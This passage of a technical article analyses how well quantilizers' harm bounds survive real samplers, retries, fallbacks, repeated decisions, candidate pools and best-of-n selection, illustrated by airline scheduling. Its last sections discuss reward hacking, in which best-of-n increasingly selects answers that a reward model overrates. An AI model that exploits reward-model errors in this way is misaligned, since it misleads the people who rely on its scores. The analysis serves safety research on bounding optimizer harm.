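For orders above 1, the figures follow from the approximate formula (b/q)^(1 − 1/k), where b is the event's base probability. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) study the same effect, which they call event inflation, for a closely related family in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. The highest probability an event can reach in that family also depends only on its base probability and the limit, and their bound for rare events has the same exponent. Under a chi-squared limit, a rare event's probability can rise to roughly the square root of b/q. The harm bound becomes proportional to the base probability, as the quantilizer's guarantee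 requires, only as the order goes to infinity.

Heavy tails make the KL limit worse. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed base distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean while its KL divergence from the base is arbitrarily close to zero. They focus on errors in a reward model, but the theorem applies to any numerical quantity, including hidden cost.

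For instance, suppose the base probability of a cost above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, which gives an average cost of 2. A system that raises the probability of a cost above a billion from 10^-18 to one in a million adds at least 1,000 to the average, but its KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.00003. A density ratio cap of 1,000 would keep the average at or below 2,000, however heavy the tail.

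*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that a base distribution with lighter tails does not solve the problem if the concern is the worst outcome in N uses. It mixes an exponential distribution with a shifted copy of itself, giving the copy weight 2/N. For N = 1 million, this can raise the one-in-a-million outcome from about 14 to at least 24, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.00003.

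A limit on KL divergence does give some protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that it also limits average cost if cost is light-tailed under the base distribution. They also searched for text that a reward model would score unusually highly. The best text they found had a base probability of about e^-1340, so a language model that produced it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13. A KL limit therefore restricts how often a model can produce gibberish that the base almost never produces. The outcomes that remain dangerous are very harmful and rare, but not astronomically rare, as in the airline example.

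### The sampler errors side by side

The KL and chi-squared divergences so far are measured from the base. Papers on sampling normally report the distance from the target Q instead, so the next table does too. Its second column is for the airline's 1,000 near-optimal schedules, and its third is for a billion near-optimal schedules out of a trillion feasible ones, so q is 0.001 in both. In each case, one near-optimal schedule does harm C.

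| Sampler's guarantee, relative to Q | Highest expected cost, 1,000 near-optimal | Highest expected cost, 1 billion near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.001C | 10^-9 C |
| Multiplicative error 0.5 | 0.0015C | 1.5 × 10^-9 C |
| Chi-squared 0.1 | 0.011C | 0.00001C |
| KL 0.1 | 0.037C | 0.0068C |
| Total variation 0.1 | 0.101C | 0.1C |
| Near-uniform, fraction 0.5 | 0.5005C | 0.5C |

The exact quantilizer's expected cost is a million times lower in the last column because the flawed schedule is one of many more schedules. Multiplicative error preserves this benefit, but the bottom two guarantees lose nearly all of it. Real timetables have far more than 1,000 good solutions, so a small example can make total variation look better than it is.

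A KL limit implies a ratio limit, but one about as loose as the limit for total variation. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) bounds the ratio by 1 + √(KL/2)/p for a solution with target probability p. For KL = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this bound is about 225, while the true worst case is 37. For a billion schedules, the bound is over 200 million.

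### When the sampler fails

Samplers for constraint problems sometimes return nothing. For the harm bound, whatever happens next counts as part of the sampler, because P describes the schedule the airline ends up using.

A failed run can be repeated until one succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability s, this divides each solution's single-run probability by s, so the cap rises by a factor of up to 1/s. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014), in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, prove that their sampler UniGen returns each solution with probability at most (1 + ε)/(N − 1) and succeeds at least 62% of the time. With ε = 6, the value used in their experiments, the airline's expected cost is at most 0.0070C for a single run and 0.0113C with retries. In their main results, the observed success rate was at least 98%, so retrying probably raised the cap by at most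 about 2%.

A high failure rate doesn't weaken the bound if failure is equally likely for every solution. Rejection sampling with q = 0.001 discards 99.9% of its draws and is still exact. Chakraborty and colleagues' 2013 paper describes an older algorithm by Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank that may fail in up to 80% of runs but is perfectly uniform when it succeeds. (It was too slow for problems with more than about 20 variables.) So if a theorem already gives the cap conditional on success, the bound needs no further adjustment for failures.

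Timeouts are harder to account for. Both UniWit and UniGen call a SAT solver many times, and the proofs assume that it always returns an answer. In the experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues stopped any call that took longer than 2,500 or 3,000 seconds and repeated that step with new random choices. Repeating these steps favours solutions in regions that the solver can search quickly. If a fraction t of the calls in one round time out, the cap for that round can rise by up to a factor of 1/(1 − t). The increase is negligible for t = 0.01 but tenfold for t = 0.9, and these factors can multiply over several rounds.

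Shortcuts can also remove a guarantee without any visible failure. UniWit has a heuristic called leapfrogging, which estimates one of its settings from the first few runs and starts later runs from there. This reduced running times by almost a factor of ten in most cases, but Chakraborty and colleagues later wrote that it nullifies the guarantee, and they switched it off for their comparison. A designer who runs UniWit with leapfrogging therefore has no proven cap on cost.

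Another option after a failure is to draw from the base. This adds at most 1 − s to the harm factor, whereas retrying multiplies it by 1/s. In the UniGen example, the factor is 7,007 for a single run, at most 7,007.4 with the fallback, and about 11,300 with retries. The fallback lowers the score, since a base draw is usually mediocre. If the base is the behaviour of human planners, falling back means letting a planner make that month's schedule.

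Falling back on an ordinary solver when the sampler fails can greatly weaken the bound or remove it, even though the solver nearly always returns something good. Suppose an otherwise exact sampler fails 2% of the time, and the solver then always returns the same schedule. If that schedule is the flawed one, the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.001C + 0.02C, or about 0.021C, which is 21 times the exact quantilizer's. With a billion near-optimal schedules, it would be 20 million times. To keep the multiplicative error within 0.5, the airline could use the solver at most once in 2,000 attempts in the smaller problem, and once in two billion in the larger one. If the solver finds a schedule that the base never selects, Carey's result for such actions applies and there is no bound.

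An average failure rate can also be misleading, because the guarantee applies to each timetable separately and some timetables are harder than others. A sampler that works from January to November but always times out in December has a failure rate of 8%, yet the airline is running a plain optimizer for all of December.

### Repeated decisions

Factors multiply when harm depends on a combination of draws, as with the airline's monthly schedules, and drawing the whole plan at once avoids this. In Taylor's example, the agent plays two separate games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8.

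If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks a number above 0.875 both times. The base does this with probability 1/64. If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base's. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair, it draws from the top eighth of all pairs ranked by total score, meaning pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Both numbers exceed 0.875 in one eighth of these draws, so the expected cost is 8 times the base's. When each game has its own harm and the total is their sum, the expected cost is at most 8 times the base's with either method.

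The privacy literature has the same rule for combining draws. *Mining Frequent Graph Patterns with Differential Privacy* (2013) describes an algorithm that selects k patterns one at a time by random walk. The limits on the log-ratio add up over the draws, so the algorithm gives each draw 1/k of the total limit. An airline that wants a factor of 1,000 over a whole year, even for harms that depend on all twelve monthly schedules together, would need a monthly factor of 1,000^(1/12), or about 1.78. Each month's quantilizer would have to draw from the best 56% of schedules, which leaves little room for optimization.

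Sampler errors also use up the allowance. To keep the total error within a factor of 1.5, the multiplicative error per decision must be at most about 0.034 for a year of monthly decisions, or about 4 × 10^-7 for a million decisions. A total variation error of 0.1 per month can grow to a distance of 0.72 over twelve independent draws.

Taylor warns against ignoring this compounding on the assumption that harms simply add up. In Taylor's example, a program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. The base tosses a fair coin, so neither choice is ever more than twice as likely as under the base. But suppose another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and, after a million minutes, runs the result as a program. One particular sequence could then start a dangerous piece of software, and an agent that always picks that sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely to produce it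 as the base. Independent quantilizers would be very unlikely to produce it, but a limit on each decision doesn't rule it out.

Even when harms add up across decisions, the quantilizer's factors can multiply if one decision changes the situation for the next. Suppose January's schedule leaves the airline short of rested pilots in February one time in a thousand under the base. A quantilizer with a factor of 1,000 may cause the shortage every time. If February's quantilizer then picks a harmful schedule 1,000 times as often as the base would in a shortage, the combined factor for that harm is a million, even though the airline adds its monthly costs and all the harm falls in February. For linked decisions, the ratio to control is how often the system reaches a situation and takes a given action there, divided by how often the base does both.

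## Which sampling algorithms come with the right kind of guarantee?

Several published samplers provably draw each of the N near-optimal solutions with probability at most 1/N, or a small multiple of it. If the base distribution is uniform, any of them would preserve a quantilizer's harm bound. Most have to count the solutions, at least roughly, before drawing one.

### Counting first, then drawing

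An exact sampler can pick a random position in an ordered list of all solutions and retrieve the solution at that position without writing out the list. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four yes-or-no variables. Its constraints amount to requiring that exactly one of a and b is true and at least one of c and d is true, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 solutions.

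Suppose the random position is 3, and "false" comes before "true" in the ordering. The variable a is false in three solutions, so the third solution is among them. None of those has b false, so b is true. Only one has c false, so c is true, which leaves two solutions. The one with d false comes first, so the third solution has d true.

The chance of ending up there is 3/6 × 3/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The same cancellation occurs for every solution of every problem, so each solution has probability exactly 1/N and the harm factor is 1/q.

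This method can also handle some non-uniform bases. If the base gives each decision its own independent probability, the sampler can draw exactly from Q by adding up base probabilities instead of counting solutions. A base learned from human planners will rarely be that simple, because planners' decisions depend on each other.

The hard part is getting the counts. Xu and colleagues first compile the constraints into a circuit called a d-DNNF. Parts of the circuit joined by "and" share no variables, so their counts multiply. Alternatives joined by "or" have no solutions in common, so their counts add. Counting is then fast, but compiling may take more time and memory than one machine has, so Xu and colleagues split the work across a cluster and leave each piece of the circuit on the machine that built it.

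*An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator* (Ziat and Pépin, 2025) describes a sampler for numerical constraints that covers the solutions with non-overlapping boxes. The program picks a box with probability proportional to its volume, draws a point uniformly within it, and starts again if the point breaks a constraint. This is a form of rejection sampling, so the result is exactly uniform however the solver arranges the boxes, though a poor arrangement makes sampling slower.

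A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the code. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran five statistical tests on seven samplers. Two of them, KUS and SPUR, use exact counting methods that should be perfectly uniform, but both implementations failed at least three tests. Only UniGen3, a recent version of the hashing-based sampler UniGen, passed all five.

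In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that approximate counts are enough for almost-uniform sampling. Their algorithm also fixes one variable at a time, using estimated counts. In *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, Delannoy and Meel (2022) give the accuracy the algorithm needs for n variables. Each count must be within a factor of 1 + 1/n, with a failure probability of at most ε/[2^(n+2) × (2n + 1)]. For 60 variables and ε = 0.3, the maximum failure probability is about 5 × 10^-22.

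The second requirement is strict because a wrong count could bias the whole draw towards one solution. The algorithm makes 2n + 1 counts, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most ε/2^(n+2). Since N is at most 2^n, this is no more than ε/(4N), so even a failure that always led to the same harmful solution would hardly raise that solution's probability above 1/N.

### Cutting the solutions into random cells

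Hashing-based samplers need only a rough count. One example is UniGen, the 2014 algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues. The cell sizes come from their formulas with ε = 6, the tolerance in their experiments.

1. The solver lists solutions one after another. If there are no more than about 62, the algorithm draws one uniformly from the complete list and stops.
2. Otherwise, an approximate counter estimates N.
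3. The algorithm adds random parity constraints. Each one includes every variable with probability one half, and requires the number of true variables among those included to be even or odd, depending on a coin toss. Every added constraint halves the number of remaining solutions on average, so i constraints select one of 2^i cells.
4. The solver lists every solution in that cell. If there are fewer than about 26 or more than about 62, the algorithm starts again with new constraints, one more than before. After four attempts it reports failure.
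5. The algorithm draws one solution uniformly from the list.

Five parity constraints divide the airline's 1,000 near-optimal schedules into 32 cells of about 31 schedules each. (The airline could list all 1,000, but hashing also works for billions.) Suppose the solver always finds the flawed schedule first. This doesn't affect the draw, because the flawed schedule still has a 1 in 32 chance of being in the selected cell, and if it is there, it is one of about 31 equally likely entries. If the algorithm instead took the first solution the solver found in the cell, the probability of drawing the flawed schedule would be about 1 in 32 rather than 1 in 1,000.

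Some unevenness remains because cells differ in size. A schedule is more likely to be chosen if it is in a cell of 26 than in a cell of 62, and it can't be chosen if the algorithm rejects its cell. The parity constraints keep this effect small because they place any three solutions in cells independently, so a cell's size depends very little on whether it contains the flawed schedule.

UniWit, UniGen's 2013 predecessor by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses similar cells but doesn't estimate N. It adds constraints one at a time until the cell is small enough, and its proof gives only the lower limit of 1/(8N). UniGen's estimate of N narrows the search to four possible numbers of constraints, and adding up a solution's chances over those four attempts gives the cap of (1 + ε)/(N − 1).

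UniGen's proof requires ε to be greater than 1.71 and allows a run to fail up to 38% of the time. In the airline example, where the exact quantilizer's harm factor is 1,000, UniGen's proven factor therefore can't go below about 2,700 for a single run, or 4,400 with retries. Getting close to these limits is impractical because the required cell size grows without limit as ε approaches 1.71. UniGen's actual output can be much more uniform than the proof guarantees. Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million samples from a problem with 16,384 solutions and could hardly distinguish the results from those of a perfectly uniform sampler.

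Delannoy and Meel's UniSamp removes the lower limit on ε. It aims for larger cells, averaging around 200 solutions. In its new last step, it picks a random number from 1 to 802 and returns the solution at that position in the cell's list, or nothing if the list is shorter. Every listed solution therefore has the same chance of being returned, however many others share its cell. Only cells with more than 802 solutions cause unevenness, and these are rare. A bad estimate of N also does less damage than in the 1986 algorithm, because it makes the cells too large or too small without singling out a particular solution.

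UniSamp's cap applies to successful runs, so retries don't weaken it. With ε = 0.3, the airline's expected cost is at most $13,000, compared with $10,000 for the exact quantilizer and about $113,000 for UniGen with ε = 6 and retries. The proof guarantees a success rate of only 5%, but Delannoy and Meel report rates between 19% and 32% for most of the larger problems in their results.

The next table gives each algorithm's cap and how its number of solver calls grows with the number of variables n, leaving out constant factors.

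| Algorithm | Proven cap on a solution's probability | Growth in solver calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank | 1/N, if the run succeeds | n² log n |
| Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani | (1 + ε)/N, for any ε > 0 | n² log n + n log n × log(1/ε) |
| UniGen | (1 + ε)/(N − 1), for ε > 1.71 | 1/(ε − 1.71)² + log n |
| UniSamp | (1 + ε)/N, if the run succeeds, for any ε > 0 | 1/ε + log n × log(1/ε) |

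### Random walks

A Markov chain sampler starts from one solution and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two crews. The designer chooses the rules for these changes so that Q is stationary, meaning that if the current solution is a draw from Q, so is the next one. Under mild conditions, the chain's distribution approaches Q from any starting point.

Theorems about such chains usually bound the total variation distance from the uniform distribution. A distance of at most ε/N is enough for the harm bound, because no solution's probability can then exceed (1 + ε)/N, which is 1 + ε times its uniform probability.

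If the chain mixes rapidly, it can reach the extra accuracy in a reasonable number of steps. Let τ be the number of steps that brings the distance to the target distribution below 1/4 from any starting point. By a standard result, the distance is at most 2^-k after k × τ steps. Reducing it from ε to ε/N therefore takes about τ × log₂N additional steps, or about 30τ for a billion solutions. With n yes-or-no variables, log₂N is at most n, so a chain with a proven polynomial mixing time still needs only polynomial time.

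The difficulty is proving that τ is small. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that part of a sampler for random formulas mixes rapidly. The whole sampler's running time grows only slightly faster than n². However, the theorem requires clauses with more than a million entries each, and it covers total variation errors only down to 1/n^B, for a fixed power B. With a million variables and B = 3, that limit is 10^-18, while N can be close to 2^1,000,000. The theorem therefore gives no useful cap on the probability of any single solution.

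Chakraborty and colleagues say that in hardware testing, Markov chains often converge too slowly to be practical, and most changes that speed them up lose the guarantee.

A second result needs no proof of rapid mixing. If the starting distribution P never exceeds M × Q, then neither does the distribution after any number of steps. Let K(a,b) be the probability that a step from solution a leads to solution b. After one step, the probability of b is

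P′(b) = Σ P(a) K(a,b) ≤ M × Σ Q(a) K(a,b) = M × Q(b)

where Σ sums over all a. The inequality uses the assumption about P, and the last equality holds because Q is stationary. The same argument applies to every later step.

For example, take four equally good schedules in a ring, and a chain that stays put half the time and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbours. If the starting probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, then M is 1.6. After one step, they are 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, and the largest ratio to the uniform probability of 0.25 is 1.2.

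The result holds even if the chain is slow or gets stuck in one region. The airline could take a schedule from UniGen and then run a chain for as long as it likes, and the harm factor can't rise and will probably fall. But if the chain starts from the one schedule that an optimizer always returns, M equals N and the result gives no useful guarantee, so the airline needs a proof that the chain mixes.

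### Writing the objective as a constraint

SAT-based samplers have no built-in way to express "near-optimal", so the designer has to add a constraint such as "the total cost is at most $20 million". Sundermann, Vill and colleagues (2025) describe the general form in *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs*. Each yes-or-no variable has a number attached, and the numbers of the true variables must add up to at least some threshold. A limit on total cost takes this form once the costs and the limit are negated.

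SAT solvers normally work with clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. Translating a sum into clauses without adding new variables can make the problem enormous. "At least 8 of these 15" takes 6,435 clauses, and "at least 15 of these 30" takes more than 145 million. Sundermann and colleagues found that the clause-based method handled such constraints only for groups of up to 15 items. Their compiler, which works directly with sums, handled groups of thousands.

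Extra variables, such as running totals, can keep the translation short, but they can also bias the sampler. If one schedule is compatible with five settings of the extra variables, a sampler that is uniform over all the variables returns that schedule five times as often as a schedule with one setting. The designer has to either ensure that each schedule determines the extra variables or use a sampler that is uniform over the original variables alone.

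A cost limit also links decisions that were previously separate. In the example with a, b, c and d, the sampler could count the choices for a and b, count those for c and d, and multiply. Now suppose that a costs $3, the others cost $1 each, and the total cost can't exceed $4. If a is true, c and d can't both be true, so the sampler has to count the cases where a is true and where a is false separately. These counts add up to five, which isn't the product of the two original counts. A real budget links nearly every decision in the timetable, which removes much of the structure that makes exact counting feasible.

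Hashing has a related problem, because the solver can't finish listing a cell until it proves that the cell contains no further solutions. When the cost limit is close to the optimum, this resembles proving that a schedule is optimal, which often takes an optimizer much longer than finding the schedule.

### What makes guaranteed sampling hard

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani's result also works in reverse, so a fast almost-uniform sampler gives a fast approximate counter. Suppose half of the sampled schedules assign a certain crew to the first flight. The designer fixes that assignment, samples again to find what fraction of the remaining schedules make a given second choice, and continues until a single schedule is left. The product of these fractions estimates that schedule's share of the total, and 1 divided by the product estimates N. Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026) note in *SAT Sampling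 at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* that, for SAT, approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling each reduce to the other in polynomial time.

If approximate counting is hard for some class of problems, then no fast sampler can guarantee a small multiplicative error on all of them. Approximate counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. He and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard assumptions, it becomes hard for formulas with k entries per clause once variables appear in around 2^(k/2) clauses. Algorithms can still find a solution quickly when variables appear in far more clauses than that. So an airline whose optimizer finds cheap schedules within minutes can't assume that it can also sample them quickly with a guarantee.

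These are worst-case results, and practical problems are often easier. If a SAT solver can handle the constraints, including the parity constraints, UniSamp needs relatively few calls to it.

An approximate counter can also help a designer who needs to know q, by estimating the numbers of near-optimal and feasible schedules. At the tolerance UniGen uses, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, so the estimate of q is within a factor of about 3.2. UniGen allows a 20% chance that its count falls outside this tolerance, but a designer could reduce that chance by repeating each count and taking the median.

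### The sizes that guaranteed samplers can handle

The number of variables can be a misleading measure of a problem's size. UniGen's largest problem had 486,193 variables, but the values of 31 independent variables determined all the others, so it had at most 2^31 (about two billion) solutions. Chakraborty and colleagues applied the parity constraints only to the independent variables, so each constraint involved about 16 variables instead of about 243,000. UniGen took 13 minutes per sample on average. UniWit, which applied its constraints to all the variables, produced no samples in 20 hours.

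UniSamp handled all 562 of Delannoy and Meel's test problems within their one-hour limit, while the 1986 algorithm timed out on 544. UniSamp took about five minutes per sample on one of the larger problems, which had 188,361 variables.

Zeyen and colleagues (2025) tested seven samplers on a collection that included models of configurable software, typically with 1,000 to 15,000 variables. The hardest, for the Linux kernel, had more than 6,000 variables and 340,000 clauses. They kept only the 195 problems for which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 samples within ten minutes and 400 MB of memory. Even on these, UniGen3 was slower than every other sampler except Smarch, which counts solutions again at every step.

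In 2026, Nadel and colleagues still say that guaranteeing uniformity takes a lot of computation, and their own sampler gives up the guarantee for speed. They work on hardware testing, where engineers need huge numbers of samples. A quantilizer needs only one sample per decision, so an airline that plans once a month could wait a day for it. The airline's bigger concern is whether a guaranteed sampler can finish at all on a full timetable with a tight cost limit. The test problems in these papers come mostly from circuits, software and planning, so they don't show whether it can.

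## Does choosing from a pool of candidates keep the bound?

An airline that can't sample near-optimal schedules directly can still collect a pool of candidates and pick one at random. Whether this keeps the harm bound depends on how the airline generates the candidates. If they are random draws from the base distribution, a uniform pick from the best k of n draws has a density ratio of at most n/k. If a solver chose them, the ratio can be very large, and picking at random from the solver's list does little to reduce it.

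Both results follow from one formula. Call the k candidates in the final random pick the finalists. The probability of selecting solution a is then

P(a) = (average number of times a appears among the finalists)/k

so the designer has to limit how often each solution becomes a finalist.

### Candidates drawn from the base

Suppose the system draws n solutions from γ, ranks them by the stated objective, keeps the best k and picks one of those uniformly. On average, a appears n × γ(a) times among the n draws. It can't appear more often than that among the finalists, so

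P(a) ≤ n × γ(a)/k, and therefore P(a)/γ(a) ≤ n/k

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove the same limit for choosing among a language model's answers.

With 10,000 draws and ten finalists, the ratio is at most 1,000, the same as for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.001. In the airline example, the flawed schedule turns up among 10,000 draws about 1% of the time. Even if it then always reaches the final ten, the airline picks it only one time in ten, so the expected cost is at most 0.001C.

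The designer sets this limit by choosing n and k, and doesn't need to know q, the score at the cut or the number of near-optimal schedules. With a single finalist, the method is called best-of-n, and its ratio is at most n. The pools in the next table all have a limit of 1,000, but the larger ones yield better schedules.

| Method | Picks from outside the top 0.1% | Average share of the base that scores better |
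|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 draws | 37% | 0.10% |
| Uniform pick from the best 10 of 10,000 | 12.5% | 0.055% |
| Uniform pick from the best 100 of 100,000 | 4% | 0.0505% |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 0% | 0.05% |

The last column uses Sriraman and Block's formula for the average share, (k + 1)/[2(n + 1)], which counts ties as half. Best-of-1,000 is therefore a low-compute substitute for the exact quantilizer. It misses the top 0.1% more than a third of the time, but it selects no schedule more than 1,000 times as often as the base does.

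The middle column is also each method's total variation distance from the exact quantilizer. (Sriraman and Block give this distance as at most 1/n, which would be 0.01% for 10,000 draws. Their proof supports that figure only for the difference in how often the two methods beat a fresh base draw.)

The final pick has to be random to keep the limit at 1,000. If a manager chooses from the ten finalists by hand, or always takes the cheapest, the limit rises to 10,000. No selection rule can raise it further, because the manager can only select a schedule that is in the pool.

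Some teams will keep drawing until they find a good enough candidate, so n isn't fixed in advance. If the draws are independent and the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far, the average number of draws replaces n in the bound. This follows from Wald's identity, a standard result about random sums. For example, rejection sampling takes 1/q draws on average.

Sriraman and Block assume independent draws, but the n/k proof requires only that each draw, taken by itself, follows γ. This could save the airline a lot of computation. UniSamp took five minutes per sample on one of its larger test problems, and at that speed 10,000 samples would take about 35 days on one machine. The airline could instead take one feasible schedule from UniSamp and run a Markov chain from it for 10,000 steps, using a chain that leaves the uniform distribution over feasible schedules unchanged. If UniSamp's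 multiplicative error is 0.3, each schedule's probability at every step is at most 1.3 times its base probability. A uniform pick from the best ten schedules visited then has a ratio of at most 1,300. But the schedules may all resemble the first one, so the best ten may not be very good.

Using a pool of base draws also avoids writing the objective as a constraint, which would make guaranteed sampling harder. The sampler only has to produce feasible schedules, and the airline can calculate their costs afterwards. But a pool is unlikely to contain solutions that are extremely rare under the base. Sriraman and Block prove that any method that chooses among base draws needs roughly 1/q draws to reliably find a solution in the top fraction q. If only one in a trillion feasible schedules is near-optimal, a pool of 10,000 will almost never contain one.

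### Candidates chosen by a solver

A solver can find those rare schedules, and many solvers can return a list of good solutions, not just the best one. Suppose the airline's solver lists 100 of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules, and the airline picks one of the 100 at random.

Each schedule on a list of k has probability 1/k. If the base is uniform over N solutions, each has base probability 1/N, so the density ratio is N/k. With a million feasible schedules and a list of 100, the ratio is 10,000, ten times the exact quantilizer's 1,000. The expected cost is 0.01C if the flawed schedule is on the list, or $100,000 when C is $10 million, and zero if it isn't. The airline can't tell whether the list includes the flawed schedule.

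The gap widens as problems grow. With 10^12 near-optimal schedules, the exact quantilizer would return each with probability 10^-12. Choosing from a list of 100 would still return each listed schedule with probability 1/100, which is 10^10 times as high.

Randomising the final pick doesn't fix this, because the solver didn't choose the members of the list at random. The pick divides a schedule's probability of being on the list by 100, so a schedule that is always on the list is still chosen 1% of the time. Running the solver with random seeds helps only if it makes the list random enough. To match the exact quantilizer in the smaller example, each of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules could appear on at most 10% of the lists. A schedule on 60% of the lists would have six times its intended probability. How evenly solvers spread their choices depends on how they search, which the next section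 covers.

Mixing the two approaches can also remove the protection. Suppose the airline adds the solver's cheapest schedule to its pool of 10,000 base draws, in case the draws are poor. That schedule will nearly always be a finalist, so the airline picks it one time in ten, which gives it a density ratio of 100,000.

The airline could also have a solver improve each base draw before ranking the results. If 5% of the starting points lead to the flawed schedule, the pool will contain about 500 copies of it. If that schedule is also the cheapest, its copies fill all ten final places and the airline picks it every time. Removing duplicates would lower this to one time in ten.

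A solver's list is safe if it contains the whole near-optimal set. If the base is uniform, a uniform pick from the complete list restores Q exactly. For any other base, the airline can pick in proportion to γ. The airline doesn't have to store the list. For a uniform pick, the program keeps the first schedule it finds, replaces it with the second with probability 1/2, replaces the kept one with the third with probability 1/3, and so on. When the listing ends, every schedule is equally likely to be the one kept.

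If the solver stops early, it again has only a partial list. Listing 500 of the 1,000 schedules makes the ratio twice the exact quantilizer's, and listing a billion out of 10^12 makes it 1,000 times the exact quantilizer's. Listing all 10^12 would take nearly 12 days at a million schedules per second.

### Best-of-n in language models

Drawing from the base is easy when the base is a pretrained language model, because each draw is just another answer to the same prompt. The stated objective is usually a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how good people would judge an answer to be. Best-of-n then returns the answer with the highest predicted reward. (The literature calls it best-of-N.)

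In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how an imperfect reward model limits this method. The method's regret is how far its expected true reward falls below that of some good policy, meaning a distribution over answers with high true reward. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on answers from the base.

The achievable regret depends on coverage, which measures how well the base overlaps with the good policy, with lower numbers meaning better overlap. Coverage is calculated from the ratio of the good policy's density to the base's. Uniform coverage is the largest value of this ratio. Average-case coverage is the ratio's average over the good policy's own answers, so it is never larger than uniform coverage. If the good policy is an exact quantilizer without ties at the cut, both are 1/q. For the uniform draw from schedules A to D in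 the earlier example, average-case coverage is about 73 and uniform coverage is 250.

With average-case coverage K, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about e√K. For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

regret ≤ K/n + e√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because selection increasingly favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. For K = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound reaches its minimum of roughly 0.19 at about 160 draws, while the lower limit for any algorithm is roughly 0.03. At 10,000 draws the second term reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, so the bound is useless.

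Huang and colleagues construct problems in which reward hacking makes best-of-n's regret grow in proportion to e√n, and others in which no choice of n brings it below about e^(2/3). Best-of-n is close to optimal if uniform coverage is small and the designer picks n well. But they warn that it may be impossible to know when more draws start to do harm, especially for each individual prompt.

The e√n term, like the quantilizer's bound, comes from the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected answers is at most e times the square root of the average density ratio, and for best-of-n that ratio never exceeds n. The quantilizer's bound grows faster, in proportion to n, but it multiplies the average harm under the base instead of the root-mean-square error e.

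The quantilizer's bound is tighter for rare disasters, because their root-mean-square harm is much larger than their average harm. With best-of-1,000 and the flawed schedule, the square-root bound is about 0.032C, the same as under the chi-squared limit, while the quantilizer's bound is 0.001C. Huang and colleagues also assume rewards have a known maximum, which limits the loss from any single bad answer.

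### Capping the ratio with rejection sampling

Best-of-n uses one number to control both how much it searches and how far it can move from the base. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws n answers and finds a threshold λ at which the average of max(reward − λ, 0) equals β, a setting the designer chooses.
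2. It draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its reward exceeds λ. It returns the first answer it accepts.
3. If it has accepted none after n attempts, it returns one more draw from the base.

Once n is large enough, an answer's density ratio is close to (reward − λ)/β, or zero if its reward is below λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio can't go much above 1/β, so drawing more answers makes the sampling more accurate without making the selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, regret is at most about e√K, which matches the lower bound.

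Suppose the rewards of base answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005. InferenceTimePessimism then has a threshold of 0.9, and its density ratio rises linearly from zero at the threshold to 20 at the maximum reward. Its expected reward is about 0.967. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio of 20 samples evenly from the top 5% and has an expected reward of 0.975, as expected from Taylor's theorem. InferenceTimePessimism gets the highest reward for a given chi-squared divergence, which suits errors measured by their mean square. But for an unknown cost with no upper limit, the largest ratio is the relevant measure, and the quantilizer has the higher expected reward for a given largest ratio.

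Either one limits the ratio much more tightly than the common KL divergence penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the ratio can grow like e^(1/β). For β = 0.05, that is about 485 million, compared with about 20 for InferenceTimePessimism.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics and chemistry questions with several base models and four reward models. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose with n and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and 8,192 answers per question, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw. InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, both methods improved accuracy by more than 12%, and best-of-n was slightly ahead.

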